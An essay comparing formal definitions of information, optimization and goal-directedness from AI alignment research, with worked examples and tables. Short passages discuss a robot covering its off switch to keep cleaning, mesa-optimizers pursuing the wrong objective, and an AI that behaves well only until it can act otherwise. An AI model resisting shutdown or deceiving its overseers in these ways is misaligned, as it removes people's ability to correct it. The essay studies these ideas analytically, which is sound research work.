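2. When all outcomes are equally likely, having more of them means more uncertainty.
3. If a choice happens in two stages, the total uncertainty is that of the first stage plus that of the later stage, weighted by how often the later stage occurs.

Three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have an entropy of 1.46 bits. Tossing a fair coin and then, half the time, choosing between two outcomes with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 gives the same three probabilities. The coin toss has 1 bit of entropy and the later choice has 0.92, and 1 + ½ × 0.92 is also 1.46. Shannon proved that entropy is the only measure that meets all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit.

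The requirements exclude another sensible measure of uncertainty, the chance that two independent draws give different outcomes. This measure meets the first two requirements but fails the third, because it gives 0.61 for the three outcomes when the choice is made in one step and 0.5 + ½ × 0.44, or 0.72, when it is made in two.

Anyone who prefers the rival measure has to reject the third requirement, so two people who disagree about the measures can discuss whether uncertainty should add up over stages instead of arguing about which measure "really" captures uncertainty. Turner describes this as splitting the question of whether a formula captures the right thing into two smaller ones: whether we really need the desiderata, and whether they are correctly formalized. Someone bothered by the storm forecasts can propose a further requirement, that the distance between outcomes should count,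 and see which formulas meet all the requirements.

The proof doesn't show that the requirements themselves are right. Shannon wrote that the theorem wasn't necessary for the theory and mainly lent "a certain plausibility" to later definitions, whose real justification would be in their implications. Turner says that one can't always find such a derivation.

Turner wants a measure of information to, among other things, never be negative and add up across independent events. These properties suit surprisal, which takes a single event as input, but they cause problems when applied to gaining information about a hypothesis.

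### How an attempt can fail

Apart from success, an attempt can end in three ways. One is a definition that everything satisfies. Suppose the castaway had proposed that an observation is informative about a hypothesis if it would change the credence of *some* possible observer. For any observation and any hypothesis that isn't settled by logic alone, one can invent an observer with beliefs strange enough to meet this condition, so the definition is exact but useless. *FormalRx* (2026), a classification of errors in translating mathematics into formal language, describes a similar danger in which changing a statement's content can make the intended proof trivial or impossible.

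An attempt can also produce several reasonable definitions that disagree. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (Bezzi, 2006) compares four published measures of how much information a single stimulus carries in the brain. In its example, a rat on a track has a brain cell that fires only when the rat is in one particular place. Three measures rank that place as the most informative. The fourth, based on the fall in entropy, can rank it as the least informative, because the cell's firing rate varies there and is a steady zero everywhere else. Bezzi concludes that the right choice depends on which aspect of the brain's coding one wants to study.

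Finally, the requirements may conflict, so that nothing can satisfy all of them, as the astronomer's two anomalies show. It seems that information about a hypothesis should never be negative, and that the information from two observations together should equal what the first gives plus what the second then adds.

| Measure, in bits | First anomaly (0.99 to 0.5) | Second anomaly (0.5 to 0.01) | Sum | Both at once (0.99 to 0.01) |
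|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | −0.92 | +0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Divergence | 2.33 | 0.92 | 3.25 | 6.50 |

The fall in entropy is additive but can be negative, while divergence is never negative but isn't additive. Bezzi notes that any weighted mixture of the two has the right average, so requiring only that leaves infinitely many candidates. Blachman (1968), in *The amount of information that y gives about X*, showed that also requiring additivity leaves only the fall in entropy, and requiring non-negativity instead leaves only divergence. No measure for single observations meets both requirements, so someone who insists on both has to use the average, mutual information, which does.

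## Optimization: deciding what kind of thing is being defined

Definitions of optimization don't all share the same inputs, unlike the rival measures of information, which all took somebody's beliefs before and after an observation. Some assign a number to an outcome, some describe an algorithm's internal workings, and others describe how a physical system responds to disturbances. The choice among these types largely determines whether, for instance, a tree can be an optimizer.

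### Bits for an outcome

Many later definitions respond to Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Its measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes, and a baseline that gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimizing. The score is

optimization power = −log₂(baseline probability of an outcome at least this good).

If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and an agent gets the fourth best, then four outcomes are at least that good, and the score is −log₂(4/1024) = 8 bits. The best outcome scores 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the probability that a randomly chosen outcome would be at least as good.

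The score depends heavily on the ranking. For someone with exactly opposite tastes, the same outcome comes 1,021st and scores 0.004 bits. Anyone who can choose the ranking after seeing the outcome can put that outcome first and report 10 bits. Yudkowsky raises this problem by asking how we know that no mind wanted exactly the string produced by 30 coin flips. He answers that a description of what the mind wants also has a length, and that supposing a mind is only worthwhile if it makes the total description shorter. Singling out one outcome among 1,024 takes 10 bits, which cancels the 10 bits gained. For the same reason, there is no need to suppose that a coin "wants" to land heads if we can just say that it always does. Yudkowsky's account therefore has two parts, the score and a test of whether supposing an optimizer simplifies the description.

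The baseline matters just as much. If we add 1,024 worse outcomes to the list, the fourth best rises from 8 bits to 9, although the agent has done nothing differently. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The added difficulty could justify a higher score for the desert taco. But the commenter also imagines two equally easy buttons side by side, one of which produces a taco and the other the best possible world, and their scores are very far apart. The commenter suspects that finding the right baseline is most of the problem.

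The score also doesn't depend on effort. A search that found the fourth-best outcome on its second try gets the same 8 bits as one that needed a million tries. Chance alone also gives a positive score on average, 1.44 bits for an outcome drawn at random from the 1,024.

Since the measure uses only ranks, the second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. A utility function would distinguish these cases, but it has no natural unit or zero point. Doubling every utility, or adding 5 to each, does not change any of the agent's choices.

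Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) defines optimization as changing the world to reduce its expected description length under a chosen model. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to states with higher probability under the model, and Wentworth chooses a model that assigns high probability to the states the agent wants. Suppose the model gives a finished house a probability of 1/2 and a pile of lumber 1/1,024. The code then uses 1 bit for the house and 10 for the lumber, so building the house saves 9 bits. If the number of possible states is finite, any utility function can be turned into such a model by making each state's probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. Maximizing expected utility and minimizing expected description length then lead to the same choices.

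*Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows why the 9 bits don't measure the amount of optimization. If we double every utility, the agent behaves as before, but the house now saves 18 bits.

The sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), starts from a list of requirements, an approach that worked for Shannon. The measure should change smoothly, and it should be unaffected by the unit or the zero point of the utility function. It should be zero if expected utility stays the same, and higher expected utility should always score higher. The score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its outcomes. Only expected utility itself, with some convention for its unit and zero point, meets all six requirements, so the approach doesn't produce a new quantity here, although it did for Shannon.

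Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which the same post presents, drops the requirement about gambles. It scores an agent by the smallest divergence from the baseline that would achieve an expected utility at least as high as the agent's. Suppose the top four of the 1,024 outcomes are worth 1 and the rest 0. An agent that always gets one of the top four scores 8 bits on both Yudkowsky's measure and Garrabrant's. If it succeeds only half the time, it averages 4 bits on Yudkowsky's measure and scores about 3 on Garrabrant's.

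### Search, and recovery from disturbance

All these measures treat the agent as a black box. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan argues that a definition should involve the internal details of the algorithm. Filan rejects the idea that a system optimizes any quantity that would be much lower if the system were missing or did something random. By that standard, a bottle cap optimizes for water staying in the bottle, and Filan's liver optimizes for Filan's bank balance, since Filan couldn't earn money without a liver.

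Filan concedes that Yudkowsky's full account excludes the bottle cap, because a cap is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. But Filan dislikes this solution, because a system could be easy to predict from its source code and still be optimizing, and because a liver, unlike a bottle cap, is not simple. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan looks for the opposite case, optimizers that make no difference to the outcome. One example is a robot that carries a ball to a shelf while a second robot waits to do it if the first fails.

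*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal workings. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Two programs could therefore play identical games of tic-tac-toe while only one of them is an optimizer, because it searches ahead and the other looks up its moves in a table.

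Training algorithms for neural networks meet this definition. Natural selection, which MIRI compares with them, fits less easily because nothing in nature stores a formula for fitness and checks organisms against it. Hubinger and colleagues still treat evolution as an optimizer, but warn that the analogy fails under close scrutiny.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The system includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on. A building site with its crew qualifies, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the crew puts it back. Billiard balls don't, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, because after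 a nudge it stays in its new orbit.

Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of 2 by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting an estimate to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it can still converge on 1.414. Flint says the basin includes every number that the variable can hold, but in Flint's code an estimate of −1 leads to −1.414, an estimate of 0 makes the program stop at once, and an estimate of 100 diverges towards infinity. The program still meets Flint's definition with a smaller basin, but the mistake shows how easy it is to leave a basin vague, even in a careful example.

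Flint's definition applies to whole systems, so it does not determine whether the liver is the optimizer. Flint compares that question to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting".

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that "optimization" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each, and only its final choice matters. The standard example is an algorithm that adjusts a network's weights. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, has only one flight, and every turn matters. This difference affects how one applies Yudkowsky's formula. A selection process has an actual list of options to count, but the missile's other flights are hypothetical, so someone has to decide which ones were possible.

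Demski doesn't have a formal definition of selection or control and reports that several attempts failed. One attempt defined selection as optimization in which only the end result matters, but natural selection has no end result. A commenter adds that natural selection, which Demski uses as an example of a selection process, lacks three of the four features Demski gives for a typical one. The two types also occur inside each other. For example, a chess program controls the course of a game and chooses each move by selection.

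### Four cases

The table applies the definitions to a bottle cap, a thermostat, a growing tree, and a program that searches for the shortest route through a maze and stores the answer where nobody ever reads it. An asterisk marks a verdict that the definition's author gives for that case or a very similar one. The other verdicts are inferences from the definition's wording. Selection has no separate row because Demski regards internal search as a form of selection.

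| Definition | Bottle cap | Thermostat | Growing tree | Unread search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbably good outcome, score only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the computer's memory is part of the outcome |
| The same, if talk of an optimizer also simplifies the description | No | Depends on the observer | Probably | Only if the computer's memory is part of the outcome |
| Internal search | No* | No | No* | Yes |
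| Optimizing system | No* | Yes | Yes* | Yes for gradient descent* |
| Control | Barely* | Yes* | Yes* | No |
| Shorter description under a chosen model | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the model covers the computer's memory |

No two rows match completely. The bottle cap, which most people would exclude immediately, passes only the first definition. Flint excludes it because the water merely stays where it is, and a drop that gets out doesn't return.

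The thermostat's second verdict depends on the observer because Yudkowsky's test depends on what the observer can predict. Someone who knew the weather and every opened door in advance could predict each click of the heater and would not need the idea of a target temperature. Most people can predict only that the room will end up near 20 degrees. Yudkowsky accepts this and notes that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as having intentions.

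Flint counts a tree as an optimizing system because it grows back after someone cuts off a branch, or even cuts the trunk at its base. Hubinger and colleagues say plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance.

Flint's definition counts the search whose result nobody reads as optimization only if the program corrects disturbances. Gradient descent recovers if someone overwrites its estimate. A program that checks each route once and remembers the shortest so far also searches, but it would not recover if someone replaced its record with a false route of length zero.

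Commenters on Demski's essay disagree about whether everything that searches internally is also an optimizing system. One objects that a search uses the system's model of the world, which may be wrong. A delivery van that plans its routes with an old map, for instance, might keep driving to a bridge that no longer exists. If the system is the van and its city, this is a case of search without an optimizing system, the reverse of the tree. One can rescue the claim by counting only the van's computer as the system, because its memory does reliably end up containing the best route on the map. Programs that minimize a function by solving an equation in one step have no estimate to disturb and try out no candidates, yet most people would say they optimize.

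### What arguments about learned optimizers need

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. They want a definition because such a network may search for something other than what its training rewarded.

Suppose developers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If the doors are later blue and some other objects are red, the agent may skilfully find its way to the red objects instead. Hubinger and colleagues' paper uses this example to illustrate a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective, but an agent that reached red things by trained reflex would fail in the same way. Claims about the harm such a system does need only refer to its effect on outcomes. In the discussion of Demski's essay, one of the paper's co-authors grants that behaviour causes the damage and would prefer a definition based on behaviour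 alone, but the co-authors hadn't been able to find one.

Several other claims do need internal search. The first is the prediction that training will tend to produce optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues support it with a simple model in which a training process has *P* bits of optimization power and the network will face *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Giving the network the ability to contribute *x* bits of search by itself costs *f(x)* bits, and training spreads what is left over the *N* situations. Each situation then gets

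(*P* − *f(x)*)/*N* + *x* bits.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits and each bit of search uses up 10 of them. With 5 kinds of situation, putting all of *P* into ready-made responses gives each situation 200 bits, while putting it all into search gives each one 100. With 100 kinds of situation, ready-made responses get only 10 bits each and search still gives 100, so varied environments favour search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, but the argument clearly requires a general search procedure that the network can reuse. The model also measures search in bits, by how many times it can halve the set of candidates, so the same paper uses "optimization" for both a kind of algorithm and an amount of narrowing down.

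A related argument is that training favours compact networks, and a procedure for searching any maze can be shorter than a list of turns for one long maze. Demski notes that this argument doesn't apply to controllers in general, although some controllers may be compact too. A missile could steer by formula, using a model of its surroundings and an explicit target. Developers who prevented internal search by limiting a network's computation might still get a controller like this, because it uses no computation on search.

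The choice of definition also matters for deception. Demski suggests that a controller without search could be severely misaligned, but would not plan to behave well only until it had a chance to do otherwise. This is a reason for someone who worries mainly about planned deception to prefer the narrower definition, but not for someone who worries about any powerful system with the wrong target.

The co-author chose search because they expected a searching system to still pick something that scores well on its objective when it meets very unfamiliar inputs, while a controller is more likely to stop working. They have fairly low confidence in this. The paper concedes that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. It also says that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", which makes it hard to check whether a given network is one. Filan had hoped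 for a definition that could be checked against a program's code without running it, but wrote in a later review that, as far as Filan knew, nobody had developed one.

### Definitions from 2026

Recent work has added more types. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer as a function that takes an amount of optimizing power *k*, a target function that scores states of the world, and a starting distribution over those states, and returns a new distribution. At zero power the distribution doesn't change, and the expected score never falls as *k* rises. As *k* goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on states with high scores. Power is an input here, whereas Yudkowsky calculates it from an outcome. It also has no fixed unit, because replacing *k* with *k*² gives an optimizer that meets the same conditions. The definition suits proofs about what happens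 as optimization power increases, but it can't be used to measure how much optimization a particular tree has done.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses "optimization pressure" for a parameter that sets how loosely an agent's policy is constrained. According to its results, if a capable enough agent maximizes an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, the outcome is catastrophic unless the stand-in contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. With tight enough constraints, an agent with a well-chosen stand-in can improve on the present situation.

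*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) comes closest to combining earlier ideas, since it values each component of an AI system by how many bits it removes from a description of the results. A component that raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ removes 90 bits, though it would look useless on a plot of success rates. In a protein design task, a component that repairs faulty designs raised the success rate from 68% to 98%. That increase is only about half a bit on the same logarithmic scale, but the component shortened the description by 375 bits per protein. The paper therefore requires anyone who compares tasks to report the distribution, the budget, the unit and what counts as an observation. Yudkowsky's 2008 score left much the same choices open.

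Yudkowsky has also revised the wording. The LessWrong page *Optimization*, which he last edited in May 2026, describes optimization as "a viewpoint we take on a process" when supposing a target makes the outcome easy to predict. In the next sentence, though, optimization involves the process searching for plans and actions that should lead to an unlikely target. A tree or a thermostat fits the first description better than the second.

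None of these unifies the earlier definitions. Dovetail, a research group that studies the foundations of agency, distinguishes between optimization, an optimizing system and an optimizer, which is the part of a system that causes the optimization. Alex Altair, who writes the group's wiki, says in *Defining optimization* that there is currently no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. Altair is willing to count a ball rolling into a valley as one, and would use the concept of an agent to pick out the more interesting cases.

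## Goal-directedness: ruling out definitions that everything satisfies

Every system satisfies the most natural definition of goal-directedness, which is that a system is goal-directed if it maximizes some utility function. The definition is natural because utility functions rank outcomes, and an agent with a goal should pick actions that lead to highly ranked ones. The definitions of optimization at least differ on whether trees and thermostats count.

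### A utility function for every behaviour

In 2018, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah used a simple construction to show that any agent maximizes some utility function. Suppose we know what an agent would do in every situation. We can then write a utility function that gives the agent 1 point whenever it does exactly that and 0 points whenever it does anything else, and the agent maximizes this function. The construction works for an agent that only takes actions whose names start with the letter A. It also works for a robot that twitches because its motors are connected to a random number generator, if we write the function for the twitches it happened to produce.

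Even this short construction needed a correction, which a commenter supplied. Take the cleaning robot with the off switch and the policy of always cleaning. Shah's function for this policy gives the same points as the robot's original rewards, so over ten minutes covering the switch first still scores higher. The policy therefore fails to maximize the very function we wrote for it. The correction is to give no more points after the first departure from the policy. (Shah had been assuming a world in which nothing ever ends the run, where both versions work.)

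Shah was responding to an argument about advanced AI. If an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap to a fruit it prefers, a trader can return it to its original fruit after three swaps and keep three cents. A very capable agent shouldn't lose money so obviously, so people expected it to act as if it had a consistent utility function, and therefore to pursue some goal. Shah rejects the last step, because the twitching robot also has a consistent utility function. One critic replied that an agent could in principle like going round in circles, but that training which grades results would remove this preference. That may well be true, but the argument from consistency did not include a premise about training. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, accepted the construction but thought Shah had misread the original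 claim. Kosoy took it to be only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, a utility function is the right model for it.

The definition excludes more behavior if we limit what the function can score. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* scores only the final state. Suppose a commuter can reach both the office and the beach from either of two stations, but goes to the office from one and to the beach from the other. Only a function that scores the two destinations equally is consistent with both choices. If the function can also score the journey, it can reward whichever trips the commuter makes, so any behavior satisfies the definition.

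Richard Ngo compared preferences over states with preferences over whole sequences of states in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), and found Shah broadly correct. For Ngo, consistency tells us something about real agents only once we restrict their preferences to features that people consider relevant. At that point Ngo would rather talk about goal-directedness, which at least makes the human judgement visible. (Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions, though not in the main point.)

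### When a goal is the better explanation

Another reply is that a goal has to explain the agent's behaviour. Shah's function contains a complete copy of that behaviour, so it is no shorter than a mechanical description and predicts nothing more.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already described three ways to predict what a system will do. We take the physical stance when we work out what its matter will do under the laws of physics, the design stance when we assume that its parts do what they are for, and the intentional stance when we assume that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. For example, someone playing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves but can predict that he will win. Dennett recommends the intentional stance wherever it predicts better, or with less effort, than the other two, whether or not anything inside the system resembles a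 goal. He is willing to apply it to a thermostat.

This sensibly classifies the agent that likes the letter A as not goal-directed. Its utility function is very simple, so requiring only simplicity would count it as goal-directed. But the description "it takes actions that start with A" is just as simple, so mentioning a goal adds nothing.

Dennett's idea still doesn't settle whether "better" means fewer wrong predictions or less calculation, or how many wrong predictions are too many. We also can't rely on people's sense of when the stance fits. ELIZA, an early chatbot, picked out keywords in what people typed and turned their sentences into questions. Its users quickly became attached to it, although a short list of rules would have predicted its replies exactly.

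### Five tests and two disputes

Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what people had written about goal-directedness and drew five tests from it:

1. Not every utility function counts as a goal.
2. The more goal-directed a system is, the better its goals predict its behaviour compared with a mechanical account.
3. More goal-directed systems adapt better when their environment changes.
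4. More goal-directed systems consider consequences further in the future.
5. A system needs only a minimal ability to achieve its goal, but the more goal-directed it is, the more efficiently it pursues the goal.

Shimi and colleagues offer these as a record of other people's intuitions, which they don't necessarily share. They found nobody who disputed the third, at least for competent systems. The fourth, far-sightedness, comes almost entirely from writing on AI alignment. Neuroscientists contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit. In their sense, a rat that changes its route to food when the old one stops working is goal-directed, even if it never thinks beyond the next minute. Shimi and colleagues suspect that alignment researchers added far-sightedness because the dangers they worry about depend on it. For example, an AI that behaves well now in order to do something else later has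 to care about what happens later.

The fifth test divides competence into how far a system can get toward a goal and how efficiently it proceeds. Most authors don't require a system to get far, because a weak chess player wants to win as much as a strong one does. They usually expect efficiency to rise with goal-directedness, but a proposed design called a quantilizer complicates this. It ranks its possible actions and picks one at random from, say, the top 10% instead of taking the best. This is meant to achieve the same goal with less risk of extreme side effects. If a quantilizer is just as goal-directed as a maximizer, then efficiency is more closely related to danger than to having a goal.

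One commenter objected to collecting intuitions and proposed looking instead for a definition under which the standard arguments about AI risk work. If there isn't one, the commenter would conclude that the arguments are wrong. Shimi replied that it would be extremely hard to prove that no such definition exists, and preferred to formalize what people seem to mean and then check the arguments against the result. The two methods could easily produce different definitions. Far-sightedness, for example, would be essential under the commenter's method but optional for someone who wants the definition to cover rats.

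### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a device directly, by the output it gives for each input, and an agent by the function it optimizes. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that an observed system is an agent:

P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)].

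Simpler devices and simpler goals have higher prior probabilities. Suppose the shortest device that reproduces an object's winding route takes 30 bits to describe, while "it wants to reach the far corner" predicts the same route and takes only 12 bits. If only these two descriptions matter and the two stances are equally likely beforehand, the odds are 2¹⁸ to 1, or about 260,000 to 1, in favour of an agent. Shah's function gets no such advantage, because it has to contain the 30-bit description.

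In a toy grid world, Orseau and colleagues got results that match intuition. An object that ran in circles came out as a device, one that went straight to a particular zone came out as an agent, and others fell in between.

The calculation depends on which devices we allow. If we allow every possible program, one of them contains the goal and a route planner, and it predicts the route as well as the agent description does. That program is longer only by the length of the planner, which is the same for all goals. Description length alone can therefore give the agent description only a fixed advantage, however elaborate the behaviour.

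### Kosoy's measure

Kosoy ran into this problem while trying to decide from behaviour alone whether a system has a goal. Under Kosoy's definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by U and ζ, satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + *g*.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. D is a divergence that penalizes unusual beliefs by comparing them with a standard prior ζ₀ that favours simple environments. Matching the results of the policy π therefore takes at least *g* more bits than stating its goal and beliefs. Since π matches its own results, *g* can't exceed K(π) − K(U). Shah's function is about as long as the policy it describes, so *g* is about zero.

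Kosoy first believed that a definition using only program length could not work, because of the same problem that affects agents and devices. "Find the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is itself a short program, so a policy could never be much longer than its goal. Kosoy therefore counted running time and memory as well. In a later edit, Kosoy retracted this objection because no program can compute the standard prior exactly. A program therefore cannot always carry out the short instruction, and the definition using only length is also meaningful.

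The two versions can still give very different scores. Suppose an agent has to find a number that a fixed scrambling formula turns into one starting with forty zeros. If only program length counts, *g* is close to zero, because a short program can solve the puzzle by trying one number after another. Kosoy's other version adds the logarithm of the running time, so trying 2⁴⁰ numbers counts about as much as storing a 40-bit answer. If there is no shortcut, solving the puzzle then takes about 40 bits more than stating it. Most people would probably say that the agent's goal was equally clear either way, and that the 40 bits measure how hard it was to achieve. Kosoy's name for the quantity, goal-directed *intelligence*, is consistent with measuring difficulty.

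Kosoy also proved that if two policies have the same goal, the one with the higher *g* does better at it, which fits the test about efficiency. The definition doesn't include how far ahead an agent looks.

In a later version, which *PreDCA* explains, the score for a given goal is

*g* = −log₂(probability that a random policy does at least as well).

This is Yudkowsky's optimization power with policies in place of outcomes, and it has the same problem with baselines. A reader asked which distribution the random policies were drawn from. If every sequence of actions is equally likely and there are more than two actions per step, the method for inferring an agent's goal returns "act exactly like this agent", which is Shah's function again. Each action added to the goal lengthens it by about one bit but makes it more than one bit harder for a random policy to match. Making simple policies more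 likely solves this. Another reader noticed that the inequality in a related formula pointed the wrong way, which would have given good agents low scores. The mistake came from translating Kosoy's losses, where lower is better, into utilities.

### Goals as predictions

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, which MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024, also builds on Dennett's work. It measures how well one can predict an agent's behavior by assuming that it is optimizing U.

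To get predictions from a utility function, they consider every average utility that the agent could achieve. For each one they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the agent. In a single decision, these model policies have the form

m(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a)),

where β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the model policy takes the best action more and more often. The score is

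MEG(π) = max over β of the average of [log m(a) − log(1/n)],

where *n* is the number of actions and the average is over what the agent really does. It is the advantage of the best model policy over a random guess, and for several decisions the advantages add up.

In MacDermott and colleagues' first example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Its goal-directedness with respect to cheese is 0.19 using natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time and scores 0 with respect to cheese, even though it is perfectly predictable.

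Under this definition, doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because β halves to compensate, so this measure avoids the fault that affected description length as a measure of optimization. Random behaviour scores 0, and a policy that always takes the uniquely best action gets the highest possible score. No agent can score above 0 for something it can't influence.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right, and at each step there is a 30% chance that wind pushes it up one square. In one experiment, they made the agent choose at random more and more often, and its score fell towards 0, both when they measured it against the true reward and when they used a small neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function.

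In the other experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured agents that acted optimally. With the true reward, the score fell as the task became easier, since doing well at something easy is weak evidence of trying. With the utility function left open, the score stayed high because the agents went to the nearest goal square and so appeared to be pursuing a narrower, harder goal than their real one. Their behaviour fit the narrower goal because an agent that would accept any of four squares still ends up in one of them.

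The measure does less well on two of the five tests. If an agent's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week. That makes distant goals easier to detect, but the score can't distinguish a far-sighted agent from one that only wants tomorrow to look a certain way. The measure also does less well on adapting to change, because it covers only the situations that the agent actually meets. Two policies that differ in almost nothing except the first move can end up in different parts of the world and get very different scores.

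### One choice between two actions

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and takes the better one with probability 0.75. Under the definition Shah criticized, the agent maximizes a utility function only if that function scores both actions equally. With any other function, the agent would do better by always taking the higher-scoring action.

For the entropy measure, the best model policy also takes the better action 75% of the time, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.1. A random guess has an average surprisal of 1 bit and this policy has an entropy of H(0.75) = 0.81 bits, so the score is 1 − 0.81, or about 0.19 bits. (The 80% mouse also scores 0.19 in natural logarithms, but this is a coincidence.) A hundred such choices would score 19 bits, while a single perfect choice scores 1 bit, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't comparable.

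An agent that picks the better action only 25% of the time also scores 0.19 bits. The model policies cover every achievable average utility, including those below chance, so β can be any real number or plus or minus infinity, and here it is about −1.1. MacDermott and colleagues introduce the model policies as covering all levels of competence that an agent optimizing U could have, which would suggest requiring β ≥ 0. The agent would then score 0. In a footnote, they acknowledge that an agent that makes things as bad as possible scores as high as one that makes them as good as possible. They defend this by saying that the score reflects how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, and they mention that results worse than chance could be given a minus sign.

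Kosoy's original measure gives about zero for both agents, because the program "take the better action" does at least as well as either of them and is hardly longer than the statement of the goal. The later version requires a specified set of random policies. The table assumes that a random policy's chance of taking the better action is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When the goal is unknown, the table uses the higher of the scores for the two opposite goals.

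| Measure, in bits | Takes the better action 100% of the time | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy measure, goal known | 1 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 1 |
| The same, with β at least 0 | 1 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a minus sign below chance | 1 | 0.19 | 0 | −0.19 | −1 |
| Entropy measure, goal unknown | 1 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Kosoy's later measure, goal known | Infinite | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0 |
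| Kosoy's later measure, goal unknown | Infinite | 2 | 1 | 2 | Infinite |

The 25% agent shows that the first three rows are different definitions, though they could be mistaken for the same one. The coin-flipping agent shows that the entropy measure differs from Kosoy's, which gives that agent 1 bit because half of all random policies do at least as well. Kosoy's numbers also depend on the baseline. If each random policy always takes the same action, every agent in the table scores 1 bit for the known goal, except the one that never takes the better action.

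When the goal is unknown, the three versions of the entropy measure agree, because an agent that does badly by one goal does well by its opposite. But the score then doesn't show which goal the agent has. The agent might be pursuing the opposite goal competently or the original one in a perverse way. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour can't, in general, determine which explanation is right. There is no unique way to divide a policy into a goal and a planning method, and observing the agent in more environments doesn't help.

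A bigger problem, shown in the last column, is that an agent that always takes the same action gets the maximum of 1 bit when the goal is unknown, so any fixed habit counts as perfectly goal-directed. Shah's construction applies here too, because in this tiny example the outcome is just a record of the action. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the utility function can refer to an agent's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the highest score on their measure. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would not be very insightful.

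### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these choices of variables, goals and baselines that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. As part of their case, they ask what exactly a mouse wants when it wants cheese. They also test the entropy measure on some strange examples.

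In one of these, the grid contains no cheese, so every route is equally good. They argue that wandering is therefore indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that any agent counts as directed at anything outside its influence. The formula gives every mouse 0 here, which they take to mean that all behaviour is equally goal-directed. It seems more natural to read 0 as no evidence of a goal. They note that a stone that wants cheese but can't move also gets 0.

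Their black hole example is harder to dismiss. A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it turns. If the model has a single state called "in the black hole", nothing the mouse does affects its utility and it scores 0. If the model records which side the mouse fell in from, a mouse that always turns left can score the maximum for the goal of falling in from the left. The score therefore depends on whether the person drawing the model treats falling in as one outcome or two.

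Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each of which sees the other's decision and responds to it. The causal graph then contains a loop, which the entropy measure doesn't allow, and the methods that do allow loops soon need too much computation. The problem arises partly because each mouse sees a decision that the other makes at the same moment. Dividing the scene into shorter steps would remove the loop but make the model larger. They add that a phenomenon can be real even if a particular model can't measure it.

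Defenders of measurement can accept much of this. A goal-directedness score, like the phrase "on the left", depends on unstated inputs, but it is objective once those inputs are fixed. Two laboratories that agree on the variables, the possible goals and the range of β will calculate the same score. MacDermott and colleagues already describe their measure as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and they warn that a low score may only mean that the set omits the variable that the system's goal concerns.

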